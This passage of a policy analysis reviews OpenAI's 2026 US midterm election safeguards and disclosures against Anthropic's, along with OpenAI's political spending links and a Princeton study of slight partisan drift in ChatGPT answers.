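OpenAI wrote in its 2026 plan that its detection and enforcement systems had "continued to improve since 2024", but gave no numbers, such as how many accounts it had closed for scaled campaign messaging or how often ChatGPT had refused to help someone mislead voters. Panditharatne and colleagues had already recommended a law that would require AI companies to publish the volume of political deepfakes made with their tools.

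OpenAI's main answer is its series of threat reports, which it promised to continue. The reports are detailed and useful, but those from June, August and October 2026 all concerned operations linked to China, Russia or Iran. They don't show whether OpenAI ever acted against an American campaign that sent voters thousands of AI-written texts.

Companies can publish more data on election use, as Anthropic has done. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. It estimated that 0.51% of US conversations on the Claude app were about elections or voting, that 0.01% involved asking whom or what to vote for, and that 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules.

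The last figure is rough, because 0.002% of the whole sample is only about five conversations. It also leaves out any violations that Anthropic's analysis failed to recognise, and it isn't a count of closed accounts. Still, outsiders can compare it with later rates. OpenAI could probably produce a similar figure, since it had already used a sample of real ChatGPT conversations to estimate political bias.

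Even a low rate of violations could add up to a large number. ChatGPT handled about 330 million prompts a day from the United States in 2025, so if 0.002% of them broke the election rules, there would be 6,600 violations a day. This figure only illustrates the scale, because conversations and prompts are different units and ChatGPT's users may behave differently from Claude's.

### Safeguards that arrived in October

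OpenAI published its 2026 plan five months before the midterms, but it reported only two weeks before the vote that the voting information, the cartoon rule and several other important safeguards were in place. Ahmed wrote on 23 October that fixing the remaining flaws would take time.

WPXI's *OpenAI launches election war room* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Josh Lawson presenting the centre as the continuation of "yearslong work". That is fair for the investigations of influence operations, which OpenAI had reported on since 2024, and for the watermark, which it added in May. OpenAI had also said in its May post that the data partnerships would start in the fall, and this timing did no harm because live counts have no use before the polls close.

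The defence is weaker for the cartoon rule. According to WPXI, ChatGPT was meant to draw a cartoon when someone asked for, say, a photo of long voting lines. OpenAI had known since the 2024 election that users could get realistic fake voting scenes from ChatGPT, because CCDH had shown this that year. OpenAI introduced the rule when some Americans were already voting.

Late launches also leave outsiders little time to find mistakes. If researchers had been able to try the voting feature in August, they could have reported a wrong deadline and OpenAI could have corrected it before registration closed.

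### OpenAI's own political interests

OpenAI wants Congress and the states to pass some AI laws and reject others, and its staff and leaders give money to political groups. It also decides what ChatGPT may write about politics.

The best-known group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million in 2025 and the same amount to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, according to Gizmodo (2026).

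Some OpenAI employees objected. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense May 2026 meeting at which staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. Lehane had advised on setting up the PAC.

OpenAI replied on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*. The company said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that it didn't direct Leading the Future, and that "no outside political group" spoke for it.

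Transformer found a contradictory account from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC. Leamer had written in a text message that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and he later said that the "corporate funders all have a say". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans' donations to Leading the Future, which funds his group. His messages are a reason to doubt that the separation is as complete as OpenAI says, but they don't prove that the company gave money.

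Build American AI also admitted that an outside vendor had run anonymous fake accounts on X on its behalf. OpenAI bans accounts that use its tools for this kind of deception, and in its June post it criticised advocacy groups that fake grassroots support. It is unclear whether the vendor used ChatGPT.

OpenAI's employees support different sides. Leading the Future spent millions opposing Alex Bores, who sponsored an AI safety law in New York. But people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates, according to Inc. (2026). Some also supported Guardrails, a group that favours AI regulation. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised.

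During 2026, OpenAI also dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one with mandatory outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, says in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) that he was pleasantly surprised. Lehane's strategy was to build national rules state by state while Congress was deadlocked.

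Two days before the midterms, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *OpenAI's post-election power play*, reported that OpenAI would start a policy and publicity campaign right after the vote. It planned to propose mandatory safeguards, which Lehane called "speed limits", for the most powerful models, and to rename its data centres "AI compute campuses". Lehane wanted to influence the new Congress and candidates for the 2028 presidential election. ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) reported that OpenAI released its data centre policies on 5 November, after a landslide win for the Democrats, many of whose candidates had raised concerns about data centres.

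None of this is evidence that OpenAI tilted ChatGPT's answers, and its ad policy would keep Leading the Future from advertising in ChatGPT. But voters may ask ChatGPT about a data centre in their town or a candidate who wants to regulate AI, and OpenAI has a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI does not discuss this conflict of interest in its 2026 plan. Its bias test offers little reassurance because the company published no separate result for AI policy. Outside researchers could check for bias by comparing how ChatGPT describes politicians who support OpenAI's positions with how it describes those who oppose them.

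### What OpenAI disclosed after each election

OpenAI published its first counts three days after the 2024 vote. It appears to have published no equivalent in the month after the 2026 midterms, even though it had more safeguards to report on.

Anthropic published a review on 3 December, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| | OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
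| Date of review | 8 November | Apparently none by early December | 3 December |
| Use by voters | About 1 million responses with a voting link; 2 million about results | No counts | More than 5% of US Claude conversations on election day were about elections or voting |
| Misuse | More than 250,000 refused requests for pictures of five politicians | No counts | 0.002% of conversations in the October sample; "rare" in the December review |

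Anthropic published only percentages and OpenAI's 2024 figures were only counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how often either company's safeguards failed.

Anthropic reported that most users wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and may find few reliable sources online. If ChatGPT users behave similarly, OpenAI's work on neutrality matters most there, because its answers are hardest to check.

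OpenAI may yet publish more, although its December report to Brazil's electoral court won't cover the American vote.

### Early reviews of the midterms

A month after the 2026 vote, reviewers had not yet published an assessment of AI's role as broad as those of 2024, and the first studies address narrower questions. The 2024 assessments also took more than a month. PolitiFact published Tuquero's review six weeks after that election, and the Brennan Center took three months.

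The study most relevant to OpenAI is *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University. Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without information about which answers were personalised.

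The researchers were right to ask twice in each mode, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing changes. This let them measure the ordinary variation and check whether memory increased it. Memory added about 0.1 points to it on the seven-point scale, and answers with memory on also moved slightly towards the user's party. The results are preliminary, and a shift that small would be hard for any single reader to notice.

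ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, which suggests that the safeguard OpenAI described in 2024 still worked when people asked directly. The slant came from what the answers emphasised. OpenAI promises objective answers by default, and these users had not asked for partisan ones. Most earlier tests would have missed this slant because the researchers used new accounts or the developer interface, where ChatGPT had no past conversations to draw on.
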